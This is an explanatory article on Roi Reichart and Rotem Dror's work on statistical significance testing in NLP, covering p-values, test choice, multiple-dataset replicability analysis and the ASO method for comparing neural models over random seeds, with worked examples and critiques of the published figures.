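# Roi Reichart's Work on Statistical Significance Testing in Natural Language Processing

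## How NLP systems are compared, and what a significance test adds

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that develops programs to translate, parse, summarise, classify or otherwise handle human language. Researchers mostly establish progress by running a new program and an older one on the same texts and reporting which scores higher. Statistical significance tests assess whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would readily produce. Roi Reichart, an NLP researcher at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology, has written with several colleagues on how the field should use these tests.

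Reichart took a doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and held postdoctoral posts at MIT and Cambridge before joining the Technion in July 2013. All of his work on significance is joint, with Rotem Dror as first author. In 2017 Dror, Gili Baumer, Marina Bogomolov and Reichart published *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, on comparisons across many datasets. In July 2018 Dror, Baumer, Segev Shlomov and Reichart published *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, on choosing a test for a single comparison. *Deep Dominance*, by Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, came out in July 2019 and covers neural networks. A short book from April 2020, *Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, by Dror, Lotem Peled-Cohen, Shlomov and Reichart, covers all three subjects.

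Before Reichart's work on significance testing, Koehn (2004) had given translation researchers a practical test in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) had checked how well such tests work across several tasks in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*. In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) had argued that many significant results in the field were probably false.

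### The typical comparison

In their 2018 guide, Dror and colleagues start from what they call a somewhat simplified model of an NLP paper. Researchers propose a new algorithm, A, and claim that it is better than a strong existing algorithm, B, the baseline. Both run on the same test set, a collection of examples that neither was trained on. An evaluation measure turns each system's outputs into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and BLEU counts the word sequences that a machine translation has in common with a human one.

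If system A scores higher than system B on a test set, researchers infer that A will also do better on future data. This inference is the step that needs defending. A test set of newspaper sentences, for example, matters mainly because it stands in for all the sentences outside it.

### Two sources of chance

The first problem in comparing systems is that a system's score depends partly on which sentences happen to be in the test set. Koehn measured this effect with a Spanish-to-English translation system that scored 28.9 BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) on 30,000 test sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. When he divided the sentences into 100 consecutive blocks of 300, the same system's scores ranged from 21 to 37 depending on the block.

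Some of that spread came from the way Koehn cut the text, since neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and a style. When he instead built each set of 300 from sentences scattered through the corpus, the scores ranged only from 27 to 31. He also compared the Spanish system with one for Danish, which scored 2.0 points lower on the full 30,000 sentences. The Spanish system scored higher on 99 of the 100 scattered samples, by as much as four points, and scored 0.07 lower on the other. A researcher who had only that sample would have ranked the two systems wrongly.

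Training is the other source of chance. Most of the older models that dominated NLP were simple enough for training to be deterministic, so the same data and settings gave the same model. Neural networks start training from random initial weights, process the examples in a random order, and often have random parts switched off along the way (dropout). Two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes these choices, can produce models with different test scores. Dror and colleagues warn that comparing one run of each method may amount to comparing "the best models that someone happened to train" rather than the methods.

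Adding test items reduces the effect of chance in the choice of test set, but not the effect of the random seeds used in training. To compare two trained models, a researcher can treat both as fixed and consider only the uncertainty from the test set. If the claim is about the training method, the researcher also has to account for variation between seeds. The rest of this section treats the models as fixed.

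### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Write M(A, X) for the score of system A on dataset X. The difference between the two systems is then

δ(X) = M(A, X) − M(B, X).

A significance test sets up a null hypothesis, H₀, that A is no better than B (δ(X) ≤ 0), and an alternative, H₁, that A is better (δ(X) > 0). The 2017 paper and the 2018 guide both state the hypotheses this way, but the notation needs some care. If X is the test set the researcher already has, there is nothing to test, because the researcher can subtract one score from the other and see whether the result is above zero.

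The hypotheses make sense as statements about the population, meaning all the items the test set might have come from. Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) make this explicit in *Not All Claims are Created Equal* by giving each system an unknown "inherent accuracy" and stating every hypothesis in terms of these accuracies. The observed scores are evidence about them. The same idea appears in a different form in notes on the Berg-Kirkpatrick paper by a reading group at ÚFAL, the computational linguistics institute of Charles University in Prague, where X ranges over all possible test sets of the same size as the one used.

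The p-value connects the observed difference to the population. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the observed one:

p = Pr(δ(X) ≥ δ_observed | H₀).

A small p-value means that the observed lead would be rare if A were no better than B. Before looking at the results, the researcher picks a significance level, α, often 0.05. If p falls below α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that A is better. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive and does not show that the two systems are equally good.

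### A worked example

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label the same 1,000 test items. Both are right or both are wrong on 900 of them. Of the other 100, A alone is right on 60 and B alone is right on 40. The 900 items add the same amount to both scores, so A's lead in accuracy is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points.

The exact binomial test, which O'Connor (2018), in *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, presents to students as a first example, uses only the 100 disagreements. If A is no better than B in the population, A wins a disagreement with probability of at most one half. Take exactly one half, since within the null hypothesis that value makes a large lead for A most likely. Each disagreement is then a fair coin toss, and the question becomes how often 100 tosses give 60 or more heads. With C(100, i) for the number of ways to choose i tosses out of 100,

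p = Σ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from i = 60 to 100, ≈ 0.028.

At α = 0.05 the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. This test is one-sided, so only a lead for A counts against the null. To test for a difference in either direction, the researcher would double the p-value to about 0.057 and would not reject. Because the choice between the two tests can change the outcome, the researcher has to make it before seeing the results.

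The size of the lead does not determine the p-value. In every row below A is ahead by the same 2 points.

| Test items | Disagreements | Only A right | Only B right | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 210 | 190 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | below 0.000000001 |

More test items make the same lead more convincing. The three middle rows are less obvious. When two systems behave almost alike, noise affects the difference between their scores less, so a small lead means more. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this pattern in real systems. According to the ÚFAL notes on their results, a gain of about 0.28 BLEU was usually enough for significance between related translation systems on one test set of 2,034 sentences, while unrelated systems needed about 0.37. Rules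 of thumb such as "half a BLEU point is significant" therefore hold, at best, for one test set and one kind of comparison.

### Errors, power and effect size

A type I error is declaring A better when it is not, and a type II error is failing to detect that A is better when it is. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, or one minus its type II error rate. The usual approach is to cap the probability of a type I error at α and prefer the most powerful test that respects the cap.

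The coin-toss example shows how low power can be. With 100 disagreements and α = 0.05, A needs to win at least 59 of them. If A wins 60% of disagreements in the population, it will reach 59 only about 62% of the time, so a real improvement will go undetected in nearly two experiments out of five. With 250 test items and 25 disagreements, A needs at least 18 wins, and power drops to about 15%.

Small experiments can also exaggerate improvements. With 25 disagreements, as in the smaller experiment, a system must win at least 18 to 7 for its lead to be significant. That is a lead of 4.4 points, more than double the true lead of 2, so any significant lead overstates the improvement. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a later paper on power in NLP, argues that if typical experiments across the field are too small, many real gains go unnoticed and many apparent gains are exaggerated.

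Koehn measured statistical power in 2004, though he did not use the word. He treated the result on 30,000 sentences as the truth and counted how often smaller test sets led to a significant and correct conclusion. For the Spanish and Danish systems, which differed by 2.0 BLEU, this happened with 31% of test sets of 100 sentences, 65% of those with 300, and 96% of those with 600. The Portuguese and Danish systems differed by only 0.5 BLEU, and even test sets of 3,000 sentences gave a significant result just 30% of the time. One of the 100 test sets of 300 sentences gave a significant result in favour of the wrong system.

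Effect size is how large the difference between systems is, and readers usually want to know it at least as much as the p-value. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compare two question-answering systems that scored 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 school science questions. The p-value was 0.0037, well below 0.05. But when they estimated the underlying gap directly, using a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to its possible values, the 95% range was about 0.9 to 6.1 points. The evidence that the first system was better was strong, but at that level of confidence it fell just short of showing an advantage of a full point.

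### What a p-value does not mean

The p-value of 0.028 in the worked example is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that A has no advantage over B. Because the calculation assumes no advantage, it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. The p-value therefore does not mean that there is a 2.8% chance that A is no better than B, or a 97.2% chance that A is better. The American Statistical Association thought this confusion common enough to approve a formal statement in January 2016, which Wasserstein and Lazar introduced in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*. The statement warns against reading a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.

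NLP researchers make the same mistake. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 450 authors from a major 2018 conference and got 55 replies. Of these respondents, 86% said they were at least fairly confident in interpreting p-values, but only a small share answered a basic question about them correctly. The popular answer was that the p-value is the probability of so extreme a result "due to pure chance", which leaves out the condition that the null hypothesis is true. The sample is small, and the people who replied are probably more interested in statistics than those who didn't.

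If 100 of 1,000 new systems are truly better than their baselines, a test with α = 0.05 and 50% power will detect about 50 of them. It will also pass about 45 of the 900 systems that are no better, so nearly half of the significant results will be false, even though the test's false positive rate is 5%, as intended. Søgaard and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their own estimates of error rates in NLP. They concluded that more than half of findings with p < 0.05 were likely to be false, even with a sound evaluation measure and unbiased data, and proposed a cut-off of 0.0025 instead. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of new systems that are real improvements, which can't be determined from a p-value.

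Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a more encouraging result for one task, parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. O'Connor reprints their experiment in his slides. They treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied American English, as the whole population, so they knew which of any two parsers was truly better. Then they drew many test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. Among 942 comparisons with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, the parser that scored higher on the test set was truly better in 92%.

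That held when the test set was a random draw from the population of interest, which it seldom is in practice. The same researchers took parser comparisons with p-values near 0.05 on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus and checked whether the same parser won on other text. It did in 83% of cases on one other section of the newspaper and in 71% on another. On the Brown corpus the figure was 48%, no better than chance. Even when the p-value on the newspaper text was between 0.00125 and 0.0025, the winning parser was also better on the Brown corpus only 73% of the time.

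## Choosing a test for one dataset, and counting wins across several

The coin-toss test in the worked example suits accuracy, where each item is simply right or wrong. It does not work for BLEU, which has no right or wrong items to count, and it wastes information when every sentence has a graded score. In their 2018 guide, Dror and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing among the alternatives. It has two questions:

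1. Does the test statistic (here the difference in scores, δ) follow a known distribution, such as the normal? If so, use a parametric test, which relies on that distribution.
2. If not, is the dataset small? If it is, use a bootstrap or randomization test, which resamples the test data many times to estimate how much δ varies. If it is large, use a "sampling-free" test, which needs only counts or ranks.

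The order follows statistical power. Parametric tests have the most power when their assumption holds. Resampling tests usually have more power than tests based on counts or ranks because they use the actual scores, but they require more computation.

### How the tests work

Suppose parsers A and B run on the same six sentences, and A's score minus B's, in percentage points, is +9, +7, +6, +4, −2 and −1. Six sentences are far too few for a real experiment, but they make the example easy to calculate by hand. The p-values for this example are one-sided.

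The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, t = d̄ / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Here t = 3.83 / 1.82 = 2.11, and p ≈ 0.044. The test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be roughly normal.

The sign test uses only the number of wins. System A wins on four of the six sentences. A fair coin gives four or more heads in 22 of the 64 possible sequences of six tosses, so p ≈ 0.34.

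The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences, ranking them from 1 for the smallest to 6 for the largest. B's two wins have ranks 1 and 2, which sum to 3. If each rank were equally likely to belong to either parser, B's sum would be 3 or less in 5 of the 64 possible arrangements, so p ≈ 0.078.

In a permutation test, the researcher swaps the two systems' outputs on some of the sentences and recalculates the difference. If the systems are interchangeable, every combination of swaps is equally likely. Here, 4 of the 64 combinations give A a total lead at least as large as the 23 points in the real data, so p ≈ 0.063. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n items, or more than a million for 20 items, so researchers usually try a random selection of them. This is called approximate randomization.

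In the paired bootstrap, the researcher draws n items from the test set with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates A's lead on that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The resampled leads cluster around the observed lead, whereas under the null hypothesis they would cluster around zero. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore count how often the resampled lead exceeds twice the observed one. Dror and colleagues write only that the calculation is similar to that of the permutation test. A reader who took this literally would count resampled leads at least as large as the observed one, and would get a p-value near 0.5 on almost any data.

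The same six differences give p-values from 0.044 to 0.34. One example can't measure power, but it shows how much information the sign test ignores. The tests also have different null hypotheses. The t-test's concerns the average difference, the sign test's concerns which system wins more often, and Wilcoxon's is that the differences are symmetric around zero. A parser that wins narrowly on most sentences but loses badly on a few can pass the sign test even if its average score is lower.

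McNemar's test is for items that are right or wrong. Like the exact test in the worked example, it uses only the disagreements. With b items that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

For the 60-to-40 example, McNemar's statistic is 20² / 100 = 4.0. Under the null hypothesis, and with enough disagreements, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p ≈ 0.046. The exact two-sided value is about 0.057, so at α = 0.05 only McNemar's test rejects the null hypothesis. A common correction subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises p to 0.057, in line with the exact test. Since a computer can do the exact calculation instantly, there is little reason to use the approximation.

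### Matching tests to measures

*Appendix* (Dror and Reichart, 2018), a supplement to the guide, lists suitable tests for the field's common evaluation measures. The table gives the main ones. UAS and LAS are the shares of words that a parser connects correctly, ROUGE and METEOR compare summaries or translations with human ones, and perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text.

| Evaluation measure | Parametric test | Non-parametric test |
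|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, exact match, recall | t-test | Bootstrap or permutation |
| UAS and LAS, by sentence | t-test | Bootstrap or permutation |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | Z-test | Bootstrap or permutation |
| Precision, F1 | None | Bootstrap or permutation |
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | None | Bootstrap or permutation |
| Perplexity | None | Wilcoxon |
| Two-by-two table for binary labels | None | McNemar |

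The t-test is acceptable for measures that average many correct or incorrect decisions, because such averages tend towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. This includes recall, which divides by the number of answers to be found and so has the same denominator for both systems, but not precision, which divides by the number of answers each system gives. Bootstrap and permutation tests suit BLEU and F1 because the researcher can recalculate the whole score after each resampling.

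Some of this advice conflicts with the guide. Dror and Reichart allow the t-test for accuracy, but in a footnote to the guide Dror and colleagues treat a t-test on classification results as a mistake, even when the measure is an average. The choice of test hardly matters on a large test set. In the 60-to-40 example, the two-sided t-test gives p ≈ 0.045, almost the same as McNemar's test. The annex's entry for McNemar's test could do more harm, because it describes a table of one system's true and false positives and negatives, while the test needs a table of where two systems agree and disagree. The guide explains this correctly.

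For other measures, the guide suggests checking for normality with a test such as Shapiro–Wilk. The test's null hypothesis is that the data are normal, so it will often fail to detect non-normal data when the sample is small.

The word "small" in the tree can also mislead. Users with small datasets who follow the tree arrive at the bootstrap or a randomization test, but in the text Dror and colleagues describe the bootstrap as less effective on small test sets, and in a footnote they count its use there as a mistake. The tree and the text are consistent if "small" in the tree means small enough to resample without too much computation. The bootstrap also needs a test set large enough to represent the population, because it can only resample sentences already in the set. The guide gives no number for either limit.

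A permutation test is the safer choice for small datasets because it keeps the type I error rate at or below α for any number of items, provided the systems are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. For large datasets, computing time is less of an obstacle than the decision tree implies. For accuracy, 10,000 random rounds of swaps on 10,000 items take about a hundred million additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. Sampling-free tests are a last resort for measures that are slow to recalculate.

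### Test items that depend on each other

All these tests assume that test items are independent, but in NLP they rarely are. The guide's example is the Penn Treebank, a standard parsing corpus built from 2,499 *Wall Street Journal* articles, in which many sentences share an article, an author or an editor. Koehn's translation scores show the same problem, since they varied far more between consecutive blocks of text than between scattered samples.

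When items resemble each other, a test set contains less information than its size suggests, and p-values tend to be too small. As an extreme case, if someone copied every item in the 60-to-40 example, the disagreements would become 120 to 80, McNemar's statistic would double to 8.0, and p would fall from 0.046 to 0.005 without any new evidence. Dependence in real test sets is milder and harder to measure. Dror and colleagues leave the problem open and call for work with statisticians on how far the usual tests still apply.

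### Counting wins across datasets

NLP researchers often compare two systems on many languages or kinds of text, test each dataset separately, and report the number of significant wins. In their 2017 paper, Dror and colleagues explain why this count is unreliable. Suppose A is no better than B on any of 100 datasets and the researcher tests each at α = 0.05, with a 5% chance of a false win each time. On average, five tests will be significant anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win is

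1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

Researchers also make multiple comparisons on a single dataset when they test several evaluation measures. Søgaard and colleagues had already found that using more than one measure affected significance results in NLP.

In the 2017 paper, Dror and colleagues ask separately how many datasets A is truly better on and which ones they are. To estimate the number, they use the partial conjunction test, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published in 2008. With N datasets, its null hypothesis is that A is truly better on fewer than u of them.

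If that hypothesis is true, A has no real advantage on at least N − u + 1 datasets. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest, p₍₁₎, to largest, p₍N₎, and leaves out the u − 1 smallest, since those could all come from real wins. The question is then whether chance alone could plausibly produce the rest. There are two ways to combine them into one p-value:

Bonferroni: pᵘ⁄ᴺ = (N − u + 1) · p₍ᵤ₎

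Fisher's method uses the formula pᵘ⁄ᴺ = Pr(χ² ≥ −2 Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎), where the sum runs from i = u to N and χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom.

Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of p-values remaining. It is valid even if the datasets depend on each other, whatever form the dependence takes. Fisher's method uses the product of all the remaining p-values, so several moderately small ones can together provide strong evidence, but it requires independent datasets. The paper treats two datasets as independent if they share no items and neither is a transformation of the other.

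The researcher starts at u = 1 and raises u until the combined p-value exceeds α. The estimate, k̂, is the last u with a combined p-value of at most α, and the researcher can report that A is better on at least k̂ datasets. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability that k̂ is too high is at most α.

Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure for identifying which datasets are wins. It compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The datasets before that point count as wins. The chance of one or more false wins is at most α, again under any form of dependence. Holm's condition at each step, p₍ᵤ₎ ≤ α/(N − u + 1), is Bonferroni's formula rearranged, so the two methods always give the same number of wins.

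### The Mate and Redshift parsers

Dror and colleagues applied these methods to published comparisons. One of these compared two parsers, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English. Mate scored higher on all seven, by about 0.4 to 1.0 points. The table lists the genres in order of p-value, with the combined p-values from the two formulas.

| u | Genre | p-value | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
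| 1 | News magazines | 0.0046 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | Newswire | 0.0376 | 0.226 | 0.004 |
| 3 | Web text | 0.0823 | 0.412 | 0.012 |
| 4 | Telephone conversations | 0.0912 | 0.365 | 0.024 |
| 5 | Pivot text (Bible translations) | 0.0969 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| 6 | Broadcast conversations | 0.0979 | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| 7 | Broadcast news | 0.1662 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

Simple counting gives two wins because two p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni's method passes at u = 1 but fails at u = 2, so its estimate is one win, and Holm's procedure identifies news magazines as the dataset with that win. Fisher's method passes up to u = 5, so its estimate is five.

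A valid method can find more wins than there are individually significant results. If Mate were truly better on fewer than five genres, it would have no real advantage on at least three. The three largest p-values are 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. None is significant alone, but chance would produce three p-values with so small a product only about 4.5% of the time. Fisher's method therefore supports the claim that Mate is better on at least five genres, without showing which ones.

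That claim is fragile because 0.045 only just passes. With α = 0.01, Fisher's estimate drops to two. The individual p-values may also be inaccurate. Dror and colleagues computed them with a bootstrap size of 500, on test sets of 280 to 2,327 sentences. If each resample contained 500 sentences, rather than as many as the test set, the p-values will be too large for genres with more than 500 sentences and too small for those with fewer.

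### Simulations and dependent datasets

Dror and colleagues checked the methods by simulating 100 datasets on which A was no better than B, and repeating this 1,000 times. In one simulation, the datasets were independent. In the other, 34 were independent and the remaining 66 formed two groups of 33, with a correlation of 0.2 within one group and 0.5 within the other. Any estimate above zero is an overestimate, and a valid method should produce one in at most 5% of runs.

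| Simulated datasets | Counting | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Partly dependent | 94.3% | 4.6% | 23.4% |

The figures for partly dependent datasets show the danger of using Fisher's method on such data. Those for independent datasets look slightly off. In theory, the chance of at least one false win is 99.4% for counting, 4.9% for Bonferroni and 5% for Fisher. The reported 96.3% for counting matches the chance of two or more false wins, as does the 0.1% for Bonferroni, so the reported figures probably leave out runs with exactly one. Counting still fails badly and the other two methods stay within 5%, but they are less cautious than the published numbers suggest.

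Dependence mattered in a comparison involving Reichart's own work. Yftah Ziser and Reichart had built a model that learns to classify product reviews as positive or negative in one category, such as books, and then classifies reviews in another. By simple counting, it significantly beat an older method on 10 of 12 pairs of categories. Each test set served three of the pairs, so Bonferroni's method was appropriate, and it reduced the estimate to six. With α = 0.01 the estimate fell from six to two.

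The paper's example with the most datasets has a more serious problem. It compares how well two models, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, label words by part of speech in 23 languages. Counting gives 11 significant results, Bonferroni 6 and Fisher 16, and Dror and colleagues present these as languages where MIMICK is better. But in the accuracy table of the paper's preprint, MIMICK scores higher in only 13 languages. It scores lower in 7 of the 11 with significant results, and in 3 of the 6 that Holm identifies (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian).

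None of the 23 p-values exceeds 0.5, which suggests that each measures the evidence for whichever model was ahead. If so, the p-value for MIMICK being better is 1 − p on datasets where it was behind. Recalculating with these values gives an estimate of 3 with both Bonferroni and Fisher, instead of 6 and 16 respectively. The formulas are sound, but they require every p-value to test whether the same model is better.

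Dror and colleagues also describe when other methods would be better. If researchers can tolerate a small share of false wins among those they report, they can control the false discovery rate, which gives more power. If several datasets are so alike that they could be merged into one, it makes more sense to test whether A is better on any of them than to count wins.

### Cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers split a corpus into training and test portions several times and average the results. The test portions often overlap, so the results are not independent. In their 2018 guide, Dror and colleagues leave this problem open but provisionally suggest calculating a p-value for each split, treating the splits as dependent datasets, and applying Bonferroni's method. The result would count as significant only if A won on all the splits, or on more than a number fixed in advance.

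The proposal guards against false wins but can greatly reduce power. Suppose the 1,000 items of the worked example came from ten test portions of 100 items, and A won the disagreements 6 to 4 in each. The one-sided p-value would be 0.38 for every portion, so the method would find no wins. Pooling the disagreements, 60 to 40, gives a p-value of 0.028 but ignores the dependence created by overlapping training data.

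### The 2020 book

Dror, Peled-Cohen and colleagues (2020) combined this work in *Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, a 98-page book with eight chapters. Besides the subjects of the three papers, it covers problems caused by the field's data and research practices.

In a review with the same title as the book, Simpson (2020) describes the book as both a handbook that matches standard tasks to tests and an introduction to the theory behind them. Simpson presents choosing a test as a trade-off between validity (controlling type I errors) and power, and judges that the most common NLP tasks have clear choices that balance the two. Simpson sets aside the more basic limitation that an arbitrary threshold reduces a result's validity to yes or no.

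## Comparing neural models over many training runs

The tests described so far compare two finished models. Comparing training methods also means accounting for variation between random seeds, which can be large enough to reverse a published result. In 2016 Ma and Hovy published a system for named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in text. It had an F1 of 91.21%, and they concluded that it was significantly better than a system by Lample and colleagues, which had scored 90.94%. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, re-ran both programs, changing only the random seed. Ma and Hovy's system scored between 89.99% and 91.00% over 86 runs, with a median of 90.64%. Lample's had a median of 90.81% over 41 runs. Reimers and Gurevych concluded that Lample's system was better.

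Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, then measured how often such comparisons mislead. They trained the same network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, divided the runs into two groups, and treated the groups as rival methods. When they compared one run from each group, a bootstrap test at α = 0.05 showed a significant difference in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task. Choosing the best of 50 runs on a development set (data held out for tuning) reduced this only to 9% to 29%. When they compared 25 runs with 25 others, Wilcoxon's test and Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, gave false positives in about 5% of cases, the rate expected at α = 0.05.

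### Three criteria and two rivals

In *Deep Dominance*, Dror and colleagues credit Reimers and Gurevych with establishing the problem, and reuse their data. They set three criteria for a method of comparing score distributions:

- Its decisions should be statistically significant under well-justified assumptions, so that future runs of the winner are likely to score higher.
- It should be powerful, by which they mean able to reach a decision in most comparisons.
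- It should give a confidence score that reflects the probability that the winner will in fact do better.

Reimers and Gurevych had proposed two definitions of a better method. Under the first, method A is better than method B if its expected score is higher, which they tested with Welch's t-test. Under the second, A is better if a run of A has more than a 50% chance of scoring at least as high as a run of B. For this they suggested the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the scores from both methods together.

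Dror and colleagues object that Welch's test assumes normally distributed scores and that a mean does not measure spread. However, they compare their own method with a cruder rule, under which model A is better only if it has a higher mean and a lower standard deviation. This rule is not a significance test, and Reimers and Gurevych did not recommend it.

The other rival is strict stochastic order, in which A scores at least as high as B at every quantile. Dror and colleagues treat the U test as a test of this order and reject the test because the order rarely holds. But the U test detects a weaker condition, that A has a more than even chance of scoring higher than B. They prove in their appendix that strict stochastic order implies this condition, and they note that the converse can fail.

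### The violation ratio

Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) explain in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* why testing directly for strict order is not useful. If the null hypothesis is that the order does not hold, no test has more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α. They therefore measure how far two distributions are from strict order, and Dror and colleagues adopt their measure.

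Write Q_A(t) for the quantile function of A's scores, the lowest score that at least a share t of A's runs do not exceed. Q_A(0.5), for example, is the median. Strict order means that Q_A(t) ≥ Q_B(t) for every t between 0 and 1. The violation ratio of A over B is

ε(A, B) = ∫ (Q_A(t) − Q_B(t))² dt, over those t where Q_A(t) < Q_B(t), divided by ∫ (Q_A(t) − Q_B(t))² dt, over all t.

The ratio is 0 if A is ahead wherever the two differ and 1 if B is. The ratios in the two directions add up to 1.

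Suppose four runs of model A score 65, 90, 91 and 92, and four runs of model B score 70, 88, 89 and 90. When both models have the same number of runs, the calculation only requires sorting each model's scores and pairing them by rank.

| Rank of run | A | B | A − B | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 65 | 70 | −5 | 25 |
| Second | 90 | 88 | +2 | 4 |
| Third | 91 | 89 | +2 | 4 |
| Highest | 92 | 90 | +2 | 4 |

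The violation ratio of A over B is 25/37, or about 0.68, and that of B over A is 12/37, or about 0.32. B is therefore better by this measure, although A has the higher mean (84.5 against 84.25), median and maximum. A also scores higher in 11 of the 16 possible pairings of a run of A with a run of B, and ties in one. The violation ratio is therefore not the probability that the third criterion requires, and the method it ranks higher is not necessarily the one whose next run is likely to score higher.

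Squaring produces this result because it makes one deficit of 5 points outweigh three leads of 2. Without squaring, the ratio for A would be 5/11, or about 0.45, and A would win. The unsquared version always favours the method with the higher mean, since the leads minus the deficits equal the difference in means.

### ε_min and the decision rule

A ratio calculated from a few runs is only an estimate, so the ASO test adds a margin for error. With n runs of A and m runs of B,

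ε_min = ε(A, B) − √((n + m) / nm) · σ̂ · Φ⁻¹(α).

Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability α, which is −1.645 for α = 0.05. The researcher estimates σ̂ by bootstrapping both sets of scores. Multiplying σ̂ by the square root gives the standard deviation of the ratio across resamples, so at α = 0.05, ε_min is the observed ratio plus 1.645 standard deviations. Dror and colleagues declare A better if ε_min is below 0.5, and a lower value means a wider gap.

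The threshold of 0.5 is much looser than the original. Del Barrio and colleagues wanted to allow only a small, fixed amount of disagreement with stochastic order, and used limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 in their simulations. They also show that for normal distributions the ratio is below 0.5 exactly when the mean is higher. For normally distributed scores, ASO with a threshold of 0.5 therefore tests whether the mean is higher, as a t-test does.

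The four-run example has too few runs for the test to show which method is better. Nearly a third of the resamples of A leave out the 65 (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), and in those A scores at least as high as B at every quantile. The ratio varies between 0 and 1 across resamples, and the margin is about 0.7. Neither method gets an ε_min below 0.5, so the result is inconclusive.

### Rare failures and the best run

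*Deep Dominance* includes a comparison similar to the example. It compares 225 training runs of a named entity recognition network without dropout to 2,599 runs with variational dropout, which switches off the same parts of the network throughout a sentence. The runs used many different seeds and settings.

| F1 | Variational dropout | No dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8850 | 0.8772 |
| Median | 0.8896 | 0.8799 |
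| Maximum | 0.9098 | 0.8995 |
| Minimum | 0.0119 | 0.5547 |

ASO ranks no dropout above variational dropout, with ε_min = 0.0279. Dror and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that variational dropout's very low minimum and larger spread leave little certainty about future runs. The exact figure is doubtful, because the summary statistics imply a violation ratio of at least 0.033, and ε_min should be higher still. The difference in means gives a lower bound on the squared distance in variational dropout's favour, while variational dropout's standard deviation (0.0392) and no dropout's maximum give an upper bound on the squared distance against it.

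Someone who trains a model once and has to use it may well want to avoid a method that occasionally fails completely. But a researcher who trains several models and keeps the best has little reason to accept ASO's result here, because they will almost certainly notice a run with an F1 of 0.01 on the development set and can discard it. In the four-run example, if each score is equally likely, the best of four runs of A beats the best of four runs of B at least 93% of the time.

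That does not justify comparing single best runs, the practice that produced the false positives Reimers and Gurevych found. A development set can reveal failed runs but is poor at ranking good ones. For Lample's system, the run with the best development score reached 90.31% on the test set, while the run with the second-best reached 91.00%. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) recommends matching the experiment to the claim. To compare the best models that two architectures can produce, researchers should tune the seed like any other setting and compare the distributions of tuned results. To compare whole families of models, they should vary all the settings, since varying only the seed samples a small and biased part of the family.

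### The 510 comparisons

Dror and colleagues applied all three methods to 510 pairs of neural taggers, which label words or phrases in a sentence. They used a significance level of 0.05 for the U test and 0.01 for ASO.

| Methods that named a winner | Share of comparisons | Average ε |
|---|---|---|
| U test, mean and deviation rule, ASO | 0.98% | 0.0 |
| Mean and deviation rule, ASO | 48.04% | 0.072 |
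| ASO only | 50.98% | 0.202 |

ASO reached a decision in every comparison, the rule based on means and deviations in 49.01% of them, and strict order in 0.98%, or five comparisons. The last figure is strangely low, because a U test at the 0.05 level should have produced about 25 significant differences by chance even if no two taggers differed. It looks more like a count of pairs in which strict order held, or the result of testing in only one direction.

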